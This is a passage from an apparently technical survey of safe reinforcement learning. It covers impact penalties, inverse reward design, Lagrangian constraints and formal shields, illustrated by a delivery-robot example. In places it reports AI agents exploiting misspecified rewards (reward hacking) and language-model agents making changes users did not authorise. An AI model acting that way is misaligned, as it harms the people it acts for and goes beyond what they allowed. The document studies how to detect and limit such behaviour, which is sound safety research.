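The agent penalized for every changed cell did less damage than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. On the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing, because its surroundings changed no matter what it did. The cruder auxiliary reward helped on that task and made little difference on the others.

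The AUP agent had no instruction to protect green cells, so this is evidence that a general penalty can reduce a harm its designers did not specify, but the evidence is fragile. In a second set of runs on the simplest task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the first set. One auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, contrary to earlier results in small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The main comparison also tested agents on the same levels they had trained on.

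The training procedure would be hard to use around real glass because no penalty applies while the agent takes its 100,000 random steps, or while it then learns what it can attain. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

### Side effects of language-model agents

More recent work on side effects studies language-model agents, which act through software tools. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the AUP penalty to text games. They replaced the Q-values with scores from smaller language models and adjusted the penalty weight towards a target rate of violations. Each smaller model had a named concern, such as honesty or fairness, so this version again depends partly on a list of concerns.

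*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often such agents cause side effects, but does not test an impact penalty. The researchers tested 11 models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

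Listing permitted changes, the reverse of the usual approach, catches unexpected changes that nobody has named as harmful. It suits office software, which records every change. It would be harder to do for a robot, which alters many things just by moving through a shop. In the office software, asking three of the models to confirm before acting reduced side effects by 52% to 71%, but also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

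*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies these agents' actions by whether they change anything and whether a later action can undo or compensate for the change. Once an agent has taken an irreversible action, better planning cannot remove its effects. Tool designers can help by adding ways to undo actions or by delaying irreversible steps.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Side-effect penalties leave the written reward in place and add to it. Inverse reward design treats it as evidence of what the designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write a reward with particular surroundings in mind, and that the reward probably leads to good behaviour there. The agent works backwards with Bayes' rule:

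P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(k w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, given as weights on features such as grass or glass. The vector φ contains the average feature totals of an agent that follows the written reward in the design environment. The number k represents how good the designers are at writing rewards, and Z(w) is a normalising term.

If the design environment contained no glass, the entry for glass in φ is zero. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 on glass then explain the written reward equally well, and if they were equally likely beforehand, they remain so. With the slip penalty, route B could be worth −1.5, 8.5 or 18.5. The average is 8.5, so a robot that maximises expected reward still takes route B, past the display. A robot that judges each route by its worst case takes route C, worth 5.5, because B could be worth −1.5. The protection therefore comes from combining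 uncertainty about the reward with caution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose designer knew only about dirt, grass and a target. Lava covered 5% of the squares in the test maps. In the easier version, the robot had a feature for lava that the designer had not needed when writing the reward. In the harder version, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava feature. Robots using inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

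Inverse reward design worked nearly as well on the raw numbers as with the ready-made feature. Both it and the literal approach did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The classifier was likely to mistake some lava for the target, so a robot that followed the written reward literally could be drawn onto the lava. The inference in inverse reward design was also harder, because it required finding a simple reward on the raw numbers that explained behaviour planned from the labels, and working out how uncertain that reward was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the features were just the colours of the terrain, probably no candidate reward would describe the true one well.

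A cautious planner also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in the 2017 paper's example or, for the delivery robot, a new ramp that shortens the trip. The researchers suggest that the robot ask its designers about unfamiliar things, which would help only if someone can answer before it has to act.

Inverse reward design can also miss a hazard that was present from the start. Krakovna and colleagues object that it assumes the written reward is correct in the design environment. If engineers developed a self-driving car on wet roads and forgot to penalise splashing, the car would infer from its fast runs through puddles that splashing is acceptable. The method is therefore better suited to hazards that designers never encountered than to those they encountered and overlooked. It also requires a lot of computation, because the inference involves solving planning problems, and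 Saisubramanian and colleagues note that it does not scale to large, complex settings.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes uncertainty from disagreement instead. With the settings used in the experiments, the agent scores each action as

J = μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

where μ is the average value from five Q-functions, σₘ is the disagreement between them and σₕ is the disagreement between annotators who rate the reward. An action with a value of 8 and a disagreement of 1 from each source scores about 2.7, so the agent would prefer one worth 4 on which everyone agrees.

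In a 10 × 10 grid, agents earned 10 points for reaching a goal and 4 points for entering any of three traps, although the true objective penalised entering the traps. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard deep Q-network visited traps about 4,290 times, and the agent that discounted for disagreement visited them 274 times, or 94% fewer. In a smaller grid, an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but did not discount for them made 13.5 trap visits, compared with 16.2 for ordinary Q-learning and about zero for the full method.

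The discounting agent avoided the traps but must have missed the goal in some episodes in the larger grid, where it averaged 1.23 points per episode. Each step subtracted 0.1 points and an episode lasted at most 80 steps, so even the slowest successful trip would have earned 2 points.

Singha simulated the annotators and made one of them especially inconsistent about the traps, so the warning was partly built into the experiment. If every annotator had overlooked the glass display, they would have agreed about route B and σₕ would have been zero. The Q-functions might disagree at first, but this disagreement tends to shrink as the agent gains experience, even if the reward stays wrong. Inverse reward design does not rely on disagreement, because its uncertainty comes from the absence of glass in the design environment.

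### Side-effect measures under a budget

Designers can also use relative reachability or attainable utility as the cost function in a constrained MDP. If the delivery robot has a budget of 0.2 for slips and another of 0.2 for lost reachability, route A exceeds the slip budget and route B exceeds the reachability budget, so only route C is allowed. Designers then have to choose how much lost reachability to accept instead of choosing β, and few people have an intuition for that number. A strict limit can also rule out legitimate work. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that an agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, however large the reward.

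Saisubramanian and colleagues instead limit how much task return the agent may give up. Within that limit, the agent reduces side effects, which it learns about from feedback, as far as it can. The robot could exchange route A's return of 10 for route C's 6 with an allowance of 4, but not with an allowance of 3. They consider this method unsuitable for safety-critical harm because the task takes priority. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order, first restricting the agent to acceptable effects on others and then letting it pursue its own objective within that restriction.

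## Constrained MDPs trained with Lagrange multipliers

A budget rules out policies whose cost is too high. To find the best remaining policy, the learner uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that training adjusts automatically.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem in a constrained MDP is to

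maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the delivery robot, the budget d is 0.2 slips per trip. Always taking route A causes an average of 1.0 slips per trip, which exceeds the budget, while always taking route B causes 0.1, half the budget. A policy can also choose its route at random. If it takes A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected number of slips per trip is 0.1 + 0.9p, which reaches 0.2 when p is 1/9. The best policy therefore takes A with probability 1/9 and B otherwise, for an expected return of 9.11. It never takes route C, which causes as many slips as B and has a lower return.

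The Lagrangian combines return and cost in a single expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase L at the current λ. The second changes the multiplier according to the cost measured on recent trips:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises while cost is over budget and can fall afterwards.

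With η at 0.1 and the multiplier λ starting at zero, the robot first takes route A. This exceeds the budget by 0.8, so each update adds 0.08 to λ. Routes A and B tie when 10 − λ = 9 − 0.1λ, which gives a λ of about 1.11. If the learner always finds the best route for the current λ, the robot switches to B after 14 updates. It is then 0.1 under budget, so λ falls by 0.01 per update until the robot goes back to A. One update on A raises λ by as much as eight updates on B lower it, so over time the robot spends one period in nine on A. This matches the best policy on average, but at any given moment the robot is following either "always A" or "always B".

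### A penalty with an automatic weight

The term λd is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best at a given λ. What remains is J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), the expected total of

r − λc

This is the reward penalty described earlier, with λ in place of the fixed weight w. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) calls it the penalised reward and trains the agent on it directly. Other implementations estimate reward and cost separately and combine them when they update the policy. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* scores each action by its advantage in reward minus λ times its advantage in cost, where the advantage compares the action with what the policy would do on average.

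Training with a Lagrange multiplier still subtracts from the learner's reward each time the listed harm occurs, and the amount subtracted grows for as long as the average harm stays over budget. This matters for any proposal to use constraints to avoid giving an agent pain-like training signals.

### The case for constraints on listed hazards

An automatic weight has advantages when designers know which harm they want to limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, partly because designers can instead state the requirement directly as a budget, and anyone can check whether the robot meets it. With a penalty weight, designers only find out after training whether the robot slips too often.

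Finding the right penalty weight also takes work. In one example, engineers want a neural network in which at least half the connections are zero. A systematic search over penalty weights took seven training runs, including two to set its starting range, while a constrained method reached the target in one. Adjusting the multiplier slowed a single run by about 5% in one small timing test and 2% in another.

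A penalty weight that works on one problem may fail on another. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. A fixed weight of 0.1 brought torque down to 13.6% on a two-legged walker, but left it at 28.5% on a humanoid. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the same weight met the limit, but the task reward fell from about 2,990 to below zero. The adaptive method met the limit on three robots and slightly exceeded it on the other three.

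Sometimes no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. With a fixed weight w, the learner minimises cos x + w sin x instead. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at an end of the range. A weight below 1 gives π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 gives 0, which is needlessly cautious.

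In a constrained MDP, there may be no reward weights that make the agent prefer the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. Each required region has its own weight in the reward. If both weights are low, the agent spends half its time in the middle region. If one is high enough, the agent stays in that region forever. When both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one.

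The delivery robot example has the same problem. Below a weight of 1.11 the robot always takes A, above 1.11 it always takes B, and at exactly 1.11 any mixture is equally good, so knowing the correct multiplier isn't enough to determine the policy. Engineers who stop training and deploy the latest policy could deploy "always A", which causes five times as many slips as the budget allows.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multiplier to the agent's observations. They train one policy that covers all values of λ, then keep updating λ after deployment so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the constraints. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every constraint with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all with some margin. The return is also close to optimal, and closer with a smaller step size. The gain in return is small for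 the delivery robot, since "always B" meets the budget and earns 9 instead of 9.11, but no fixed weight is good enough in the monitoring problem.

Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge arguments against their position. Penalties are simpler to implement, often work well enough, and suit harms that designers only want to discourage. Constrained training can be unstable, and a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that these are reasons to improve constrained methods, and that penalties generalise no better. Their reply seems right for a harm that someone has listed and measured, but it doesn't address what the automatic weight does about any other harm.

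### How a met budget can increase harm

Let H(π) be the expected total of a harm that the reward and cost both omit, here broken glass. The policy update depends on J_R, J_C and λ, and the multiplier update depends on J_C, d and η. H appears in neither update, so training would be the same whether each trip past the display broke one pane or a hundred.

Without a constraint, the robot takes route A and breaks nothing. Under the slip budget, it takes route B on eight trips in nine, so expected breakage rises to 0.89 per trip. As with the slip penalty, nothing the designers measure looks wrong. Slips fall from 1.0 to 0.2, and the multiplier stays near 1.11, as expected.

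A stricter budget makes this worse. With a budget of 0.1 slips per trip, the robot takes B every time and breaks 1.0 panes per trip. With a budget of 0.05, no route meets the limit, and the multiplier grows without bound. The robot still takes B, because no weight on slips, whether fixed or automatically adjusted, makes it choose C.

A constraint does not always displace harm. If the shop had put its display beside the wet floor instead, the slip budget would have reduced breakage as well. The effect depends on what lies along the routes with a low listed cost, and the training data contain no information about that unless something measures it.

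### When a listed cost covers an unlisted harm

There is one condition under which a budget does limit a harm that nobody listed. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the omitted harm h is at most k times the listed cost c. Adding this up over a trip and averaging over chance gives

H(π) ≤ k × J_C(π) ≤ k × d

For example, if the robot can drop a parcel only when it slips, and drops at most one each time, then k is 1. A budget of 0.2 slips per trip also limits dropped parcels to 0.2 per trip, even if no designer thought about parcels.

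Glass doesn't meet this condition because the robot can break it without slipping. When that happens, c is zero and h is not, so no value of k is large enough. Comparing totals for whole routes still gives a bound. Route B has ten times as much breakage as slipping, so k would be 10 and the bound would be 2.0 panes per trip. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since a robot that took route B every time would break only 1.0 panes per trip.

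The bound helps most when the listed cost closely tracks physical damage. For instance, a budget on total contact force would limit many kinds of breakage, whatever their cause, as long as the harm grew no faster than the force. But people can't check this condition for a hazard they haven't thought of. They can only choose costs for which it is likely to hold. The bound also requires the policy to stay within its budget in practice.

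### Counting breakage as a cost

Suppose the designers learn about the display and count each broken pane as a cost of 1, keeping the combined budget at 0.2. Route A still costs 1.0, route B now costs 1.1 and route C costs 0.1. Route B earns less than A and costs more, so it is no longer worth taking at any multiplier. Routes A and C tie when 10 − λ = 6 − 0.1λ, which gives λ ≈ 4.44.

| Expected result per trip | Only slips counted | Slips and breakage counted |
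|---|---|---|
| Best policy | A 1/9, B 8/9 | A 1/9, C 8/9 |
| Multiplier | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| Task return | 9.11 | 6.44 |
| Slips | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Broken panes | 0.89 | 0 |

Training takes time to reach the better policy. Suppose λ is at 1.11 when the designers change the cost function, and the learner immediately has correct estimates of each route's new cost. It switches at once from route B back to route A, over the wet floor, because A is the best route at this multiplier. Each update then adds 0.08 to λ, which needs about 42 updates to pass 4.44. The robot runs at five times its budget throughout. If engineers update the multiplier after every 100 trips, the robot slips about 4,200 times in 4,200 trips, while the budget allows 840 slips.

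A larger step size makes the multiplier adjust faster but overshoot its target by more. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control problem. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess cost, so they add terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and includes both earlier updates as special cases, although its tests were all in simulation.

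*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) leaves the multiplier's update unchanged and adds a temporary correction to the policy update whenever cost exceeds its limit. The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, so that the policy doesn't overshoot. In nine simulated tasks, the method generally recovered quickly from violations, and it earned the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. All three approaches bring the agent back within a limit sooner, but they don't change what the limit measures.

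### Costs that the learner underestimates

In these robot examples, the cost of every route is known. Real learners usually rely on a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the cost still to come. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared these predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The critics in two standard constrained methods, including the controller by Stooke and colleagues, consistently underestimated cost during training.

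The learner underestimates cost because it favors actions with low cost estimates, and those estimates are more likely to be too low. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1.0, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.5 in three cases out of four and 1.5 in the fourth, for an average of 0.75. The learner therefore treats dangerous actions as safer than they are, and the error spreads because later estimates build on earlier ones.

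The remedy is a memory of states where the agent incurred a cost. When the agent enters a similar state, the critic adds an extra cost based on how close the new state is to its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. An adjustable factor keeps the extra cost from growing too large. The method reduced violations on four navigation and four locomotion tasks and brought the critic's error close to zero. Its returns were similar to or better than those of most rival methods. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the gain came from raising estimates near states where the agent had incurred a cost rather than raising them everywhere.

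In these experiments, the memory stores a state only if its listed cost is above zero. The robot would store the wet floor, which has a listed cost, but not the broken glass, which has none. Like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, this memory helps an agent avoid hazards that some signal has already marked.

A critic can also miss a listed cost entirely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The unsafe event is so rare that it is missing from the cost model's training data, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The multiplier is updated using real costs and rises every time, but the policy never changes because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of zero.

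This failure at least leaves a trace, since engineers can watch the multiplier climb without effect. An omitted hazard leaves the multiplier looking normal.

### What current benchmarks list

Researchers compare constrained methods on shared benchmarks of simulated tasks. Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark for continuous control, assigns a cost when a robot enters a marked zone or exceeds a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster benchmark with a wider range of costs.

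| CRAX task | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|
| Goal | Touching solid obstacles or entering marked zones |
| Push | The same, for the agent but not for the block it pushes |
| Circle | Entering marked zones or leaving the arena |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit |
| Height | Rising above a set height |
| Pathway | Putting a foot in a marked zone, or falling |
| Reach | Moving any part of an arm into a marked zone |
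| Lift | Letting a restricted foot touch the floor |

Tomilin and colleagues tested these tasks at three levels of difficulty and counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The standard method with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 96% of the 24 task settings, and a fixed penalty in 50%. At the easiest level, both were safe in 88% of settings. At the hardest, the multiplier was safe in all settings and the fixed penalty in 25%. This supports the argument that a single weight transfers badly between problems. The multiplier method gave up some reward for this safety, and had the highest reward among safe methods in only two of the 24 settings. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent violates the constraint, had the highest reward among safe methods in eight settings but was safe in only 71% of all settings.

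Final results can also look safe even when a method did harm during training. In the easiest version of the humanoid speed task, four methods that the researchers tracked throughout training all finished within budget. Three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget itself. If a robot were learning in a real shopping centre, those violations would be accidents.

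The cost function in the Push task omits harm to the block that the agent pushes. The agent has to push the block to a target while avoiding hazards, but the block can pass through hazards without penalty. This is a reasonable simplification in a simulation. A robot that learned from the same cost function would have no reason to keep its cargo out of hazards, and it could push its cargo through them and still get a perfect safety score.

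To test how a method handles omitted hazards, researchers need to record a harm that the learner's reward and cost both exclude. The SafeLife experiments did this with green cells. The main CRAX results include only reward and listed cost, so Wang and colleagues' caution about tests of world models also applies to these results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, makes the same point about findings on constrained learning.

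### Rare severe harm within an average

Even for a listed hazard, the budget applies to the average cost per episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Because the multiplier's update uses only the average, it is the same for this policy as for one that costs 10 in every episode.

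The delivery robot's best policy has the same weakness. It averages exactly the budget of 0.2 slips per trip, but its trips on route A average 1.0. Those are about 11% of all trips, so the worst tenth of trips must average at least five times the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming measure this with the conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. They tested five standard constrained algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost of all episodes was also over budget, so the policy failed the ordinary constraint too. In the ninth, the average cost was 19 overall and 139 in the worst 10%. In a later test on a pushing task, a policy trained with a multiplier had an average cost of 8 overall and 76 in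 the worst 10%, and it earned no reward.

Limiting the worst episodes directly was hard. On a navigation task with many hazards, the researchers tried four families of stronger constraints, some of which set the multiplier from the worst episodes instead of the average. Returns collapsed towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came near the budget. But on running and walking tasks, several methods kept returns good and the worst episodes safe. Tetteh and Fleming think the difference is whether the agent can often complete an episode that is both safe and productive. That is plausible, but every success was on a locomotion task and every failure on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two could be responsible.

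A limit on the worst tenth can still allow rarer disasters. If designers give a serious injury a cost of 1,000 and it happens once in 10,000 trips, it adds only 0.1 to the expected cost, half of the robot's budget. A test of 100 episodes, as in these experiments, would have about a 99% chance of missing it. Raising the cost of an injury to 10,000 would push the learner's estimate of the expected cost over budget only if the learner had seen enough injuries, or had a good enough model, to know how likely they are.

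*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a check on each action as well. The method calculates a cost limit for the next action from the remaining budget and time, then changes any proposed action that would exceed that limit. The check uses only the listed cost, so an action that breaks glass without a slip would pass.

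## Shields built from formal specifications

With a penalty or a cost budget, an agent usually learns to avoid a listed hazard by encountering it. A shield can prevent even the first encounter because it checks each action before the agent carries it out. But designers have to supply a safety specification and a model of the environment in advance.

### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inflow valve. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

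Engineers first write these rules in temporal logic, where G stands for "always". The overflow rule is

G(level < 100)

and a rule that keeps the delivery robot off wet floors would be G(¬wet), where ¬ means "not".

A program then translates the rules into a safety automaton, a simple machine that follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. Its states act as memory, recording how recently the valve switched so that the automaton can check the valve rule. The overflow rule requires no memory.

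The automaton can only recognise a breach, so to prevent one the shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do next. For the tank, the abstraction describes how far the level can rise or fall in a second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which is relevant to the learning task but not to the rules.

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game, which has 602 states in this example. In each round, the environment may produce any outcome the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to solve such a game by working backwards. The program starts with a list of the unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment could force a move to a listed state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until the list stops growing.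 The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can always stay safe. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

Once the tank's valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. Opening it at 93 litres raises the level to 99 at most, but opening it at 94 could raise it to 100. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening above 93 litres, well before a sensor could detect an overflow. The tank may also lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

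### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A pre-shield, which limits the agent's options in advance, requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield, which corrects the agent's choice, works with almost any agent, including one that has stopped learning.

When a shield replaces an agent's action, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose, which can confuse its learning. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways of also updating the blocked action. The agent can give it the same reward as the replacement, but then has no reason to stop choosing it. The agent can instead penalize the blocked action, but the final policy may still contain unsafe choices.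 Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may not have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself if the shield fails.

A shield also needs a rule for choosing its fallback action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool that lets the user choose a fixed action such as braking, the allowed action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value. When no action is safe enough, the tool's pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

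### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks its specification, during training or afterwards, however badly it has learned. The proof requires an abstraction that includes everything the real environment can do, correct readings of the propositions in the specification, and a starting state in the winning region.

In their experiments, every shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. The shields for the two grid worlds used exact models of the environment. These results are good evidence that the method works when its conditions hold, but they do not test what happens when the model is wrong.

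Suppose a plumber fits a stronger pump to the tank, which lets in 3 litres a second. Opening the valve at 93 litres could now bring the level to 102, and the shield would allow it. A shield built exactly as described would also stop blocking any actions once the environment did something the abstraction rules out. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the game counts such a run as won by the controller, and every later action leads to a "winning" state. Engineers could at least use the first departure from the abstraction as an alarm.

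An absolute guarantee requires the shield's model to have the right transition graph, meaning the list of which states can follow which. The model's probabilities can be wrong, since the shield treats likely and unlikely outcomes alike. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) states the graph requirement for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. If the model's graph differs from the true one, a shielded agent may violate its specification.

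An omitted hazard is different because the guarantee can hold in full even though the harm happens. The table shows what the delivery robot does under three specifications, assuming it always knows where it is and whether the floor is wet.

| The shield forbids | Route taken | Task return | Slips per trip | Broken panes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wet floor | B | 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
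| Wet floor and the floor beside the display | C | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |

With wet floor forbidden, the robot takes the better of the two remaining routes and breaks glass on an average trip. It follows the rule because it never enters the wet floor. Breaking glass does not contradict the abstraction either, so it would not set off the alarm. If the robot proposes route A and a post-shield falls back to the allowed action with the highest Q-value, the shield sends the robot along the harmful route past the display.

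The second specification works because someone added the display to it. It keeps the robot off route B and leaves only route C, which lowers task return by 3 points.

Both rules forbid places the robot can avoid. No absolute shield exists for a rule against slipping, because the robot has some chance of slipping on every route. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement in such cases.

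### When a shield covers an omitted hazard

A shield can still prevent a harm that nobody listed. Let U be the states that the specification forbids and H the states in which the omitted harm occurs. Suppose that every path from the start to H passes through U first. A shielded run never enters U, so it never reaches H. The argument also works for a shield that allows a small probability p of a breach:

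Pr(reach H) ≤ Pr(reach U) ≤ p

A shield also blocks states outside U from which the agent could no longer avoid U. The shield therefore prevents a harm if and only if every path to that harm includes an action it blocks.

For example, the rule against wet floor would happen to protect the glass display if the robot could reach it only by crossing the wet floor. When the floor dried, the proposition "wet" would become false, and the shield would let the robot cross without any warning that the glass was no longer protected.

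Designers can make a shield more likely to block hazards they didn't anticipate by giving it a broad rule. For example, they might require the robot to stay on floor that staff have inspected that morning. This rule would cover the new display, a broken tile and many other hazards missing from the list, provided that staff noticed them. It would also close useful routes whenever an inspection was late, which conflicts with the goal of minimum interference.

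The way engineers simplify their models can make an omitted hazard harder to catch. Pranger and Könighofer describe keeping only the features relevant to the specification and translating each observation into this smaller model. Könighofer's team gives temperature and the goal's position as examples of features that a drone's shield could leave out. This reduction often makes the calculation possible, but it also means that if glass isn't in the specification, engineers have a good reason to delete it from the model, even when the robot's camera can detect it.

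### Shields that allow some risk

Absolute safety is often out of reach. A gust might blow a drone into a building whatever it does, or the only way to rule this out might be to stay on the ground. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk. Engineers set a threshold and a horizon, such as a 5% chance of a crash within 15 steps. The shield then scores each action by

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × m(s′)

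The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. The term m(s′) is the lowest probability of a breach that the agent can achieve from s′ over the rest of the horizon. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds the threshold.

Könighofer and colleagues tried this in simulation with a package-carrying drone in windy conditions, using thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned to fly through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept further away from them. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way round the buildings and received less reward. The drone learned faster and received more reward with the 3% and 5% shields than with no shield.

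This kind of shield has a serious weakness because it considers only future risk. Suppose the robot can take five shortcuts in a row, each with a 5% chance of an accident, and the threshold is 10%. Before each shortcut, the shield calculates a 5% risk if the robot takes that shortcut and no further risks, so it allows all five. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Tracking the risk already taken is an imperfect remedy, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose chance sends the robot to one of two lobbies with equal probability. Each lobby has a reckless action that always ends in an accident, and the threshold is 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one lobby meets the threshold exactly, while a policy that is reckless in both always has an accident. When the robot is about to be reckless in the first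 lobby, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. Blocking the action would interfere with the policy that is reckless only there, which meets the threshold, but allowing reckless actions in both lobbies would let through the policy that always has an accident. The paper proves that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, some environment has no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive.

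They offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations that chance did not lead it to, and a pessimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as unsafely as possible. The optimistic shield never blocks a policy that meets the threshold, but it can let through some that don't. The pessimistic shield is safe, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as an absolute shield. A better compromise starts with only the safest actions and adds others as the agent proposes them, after checking that the enlarged shield still meets the threshold. It can add them only between episodes, because adding them during an episode can let through unsafe policies even though every version of the shield is safe.

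Another solution is to make the agent commit in advance to how much risk it may take in each state, so that the shield doesn't have to estimate this. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a violation budget, which is the probability of a breach it is still allowed. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that could follow. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and none may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state. With a budget of 0.5, the robot could assign 1 to the first lobby and 0 to the second before entering either. It could then be reckless only in the first.

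This budget resembles the one in a constrained MDP, but the shield enforces it from the first training episode if the model is right. It can displace harm in the same way. If the robot's probability of entering the wet floor must be at most 1/9, its best policy is the same mixture of routes A and B as under the slip budget, with the same 0.89 broken panes per trip.

### Transitions that nobody has observed

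The shields described so far rely on a model that engineers already have. If engineers have to estimate one from data, they can simply use observed frequencies. For example, if an action led to a skid in 3 of 100 trials, the estimated probability of a skid is 3%. These point estimates are least reliable for rare events. If the true chance of a skid is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten trials will include no skids, which would make the estimated probability zero.

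Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each point estimate with an interval. Their shield keeps the agent within its violation budget even under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. If all the intervals contain the true values, the agent also stays within that budget in the real environment.

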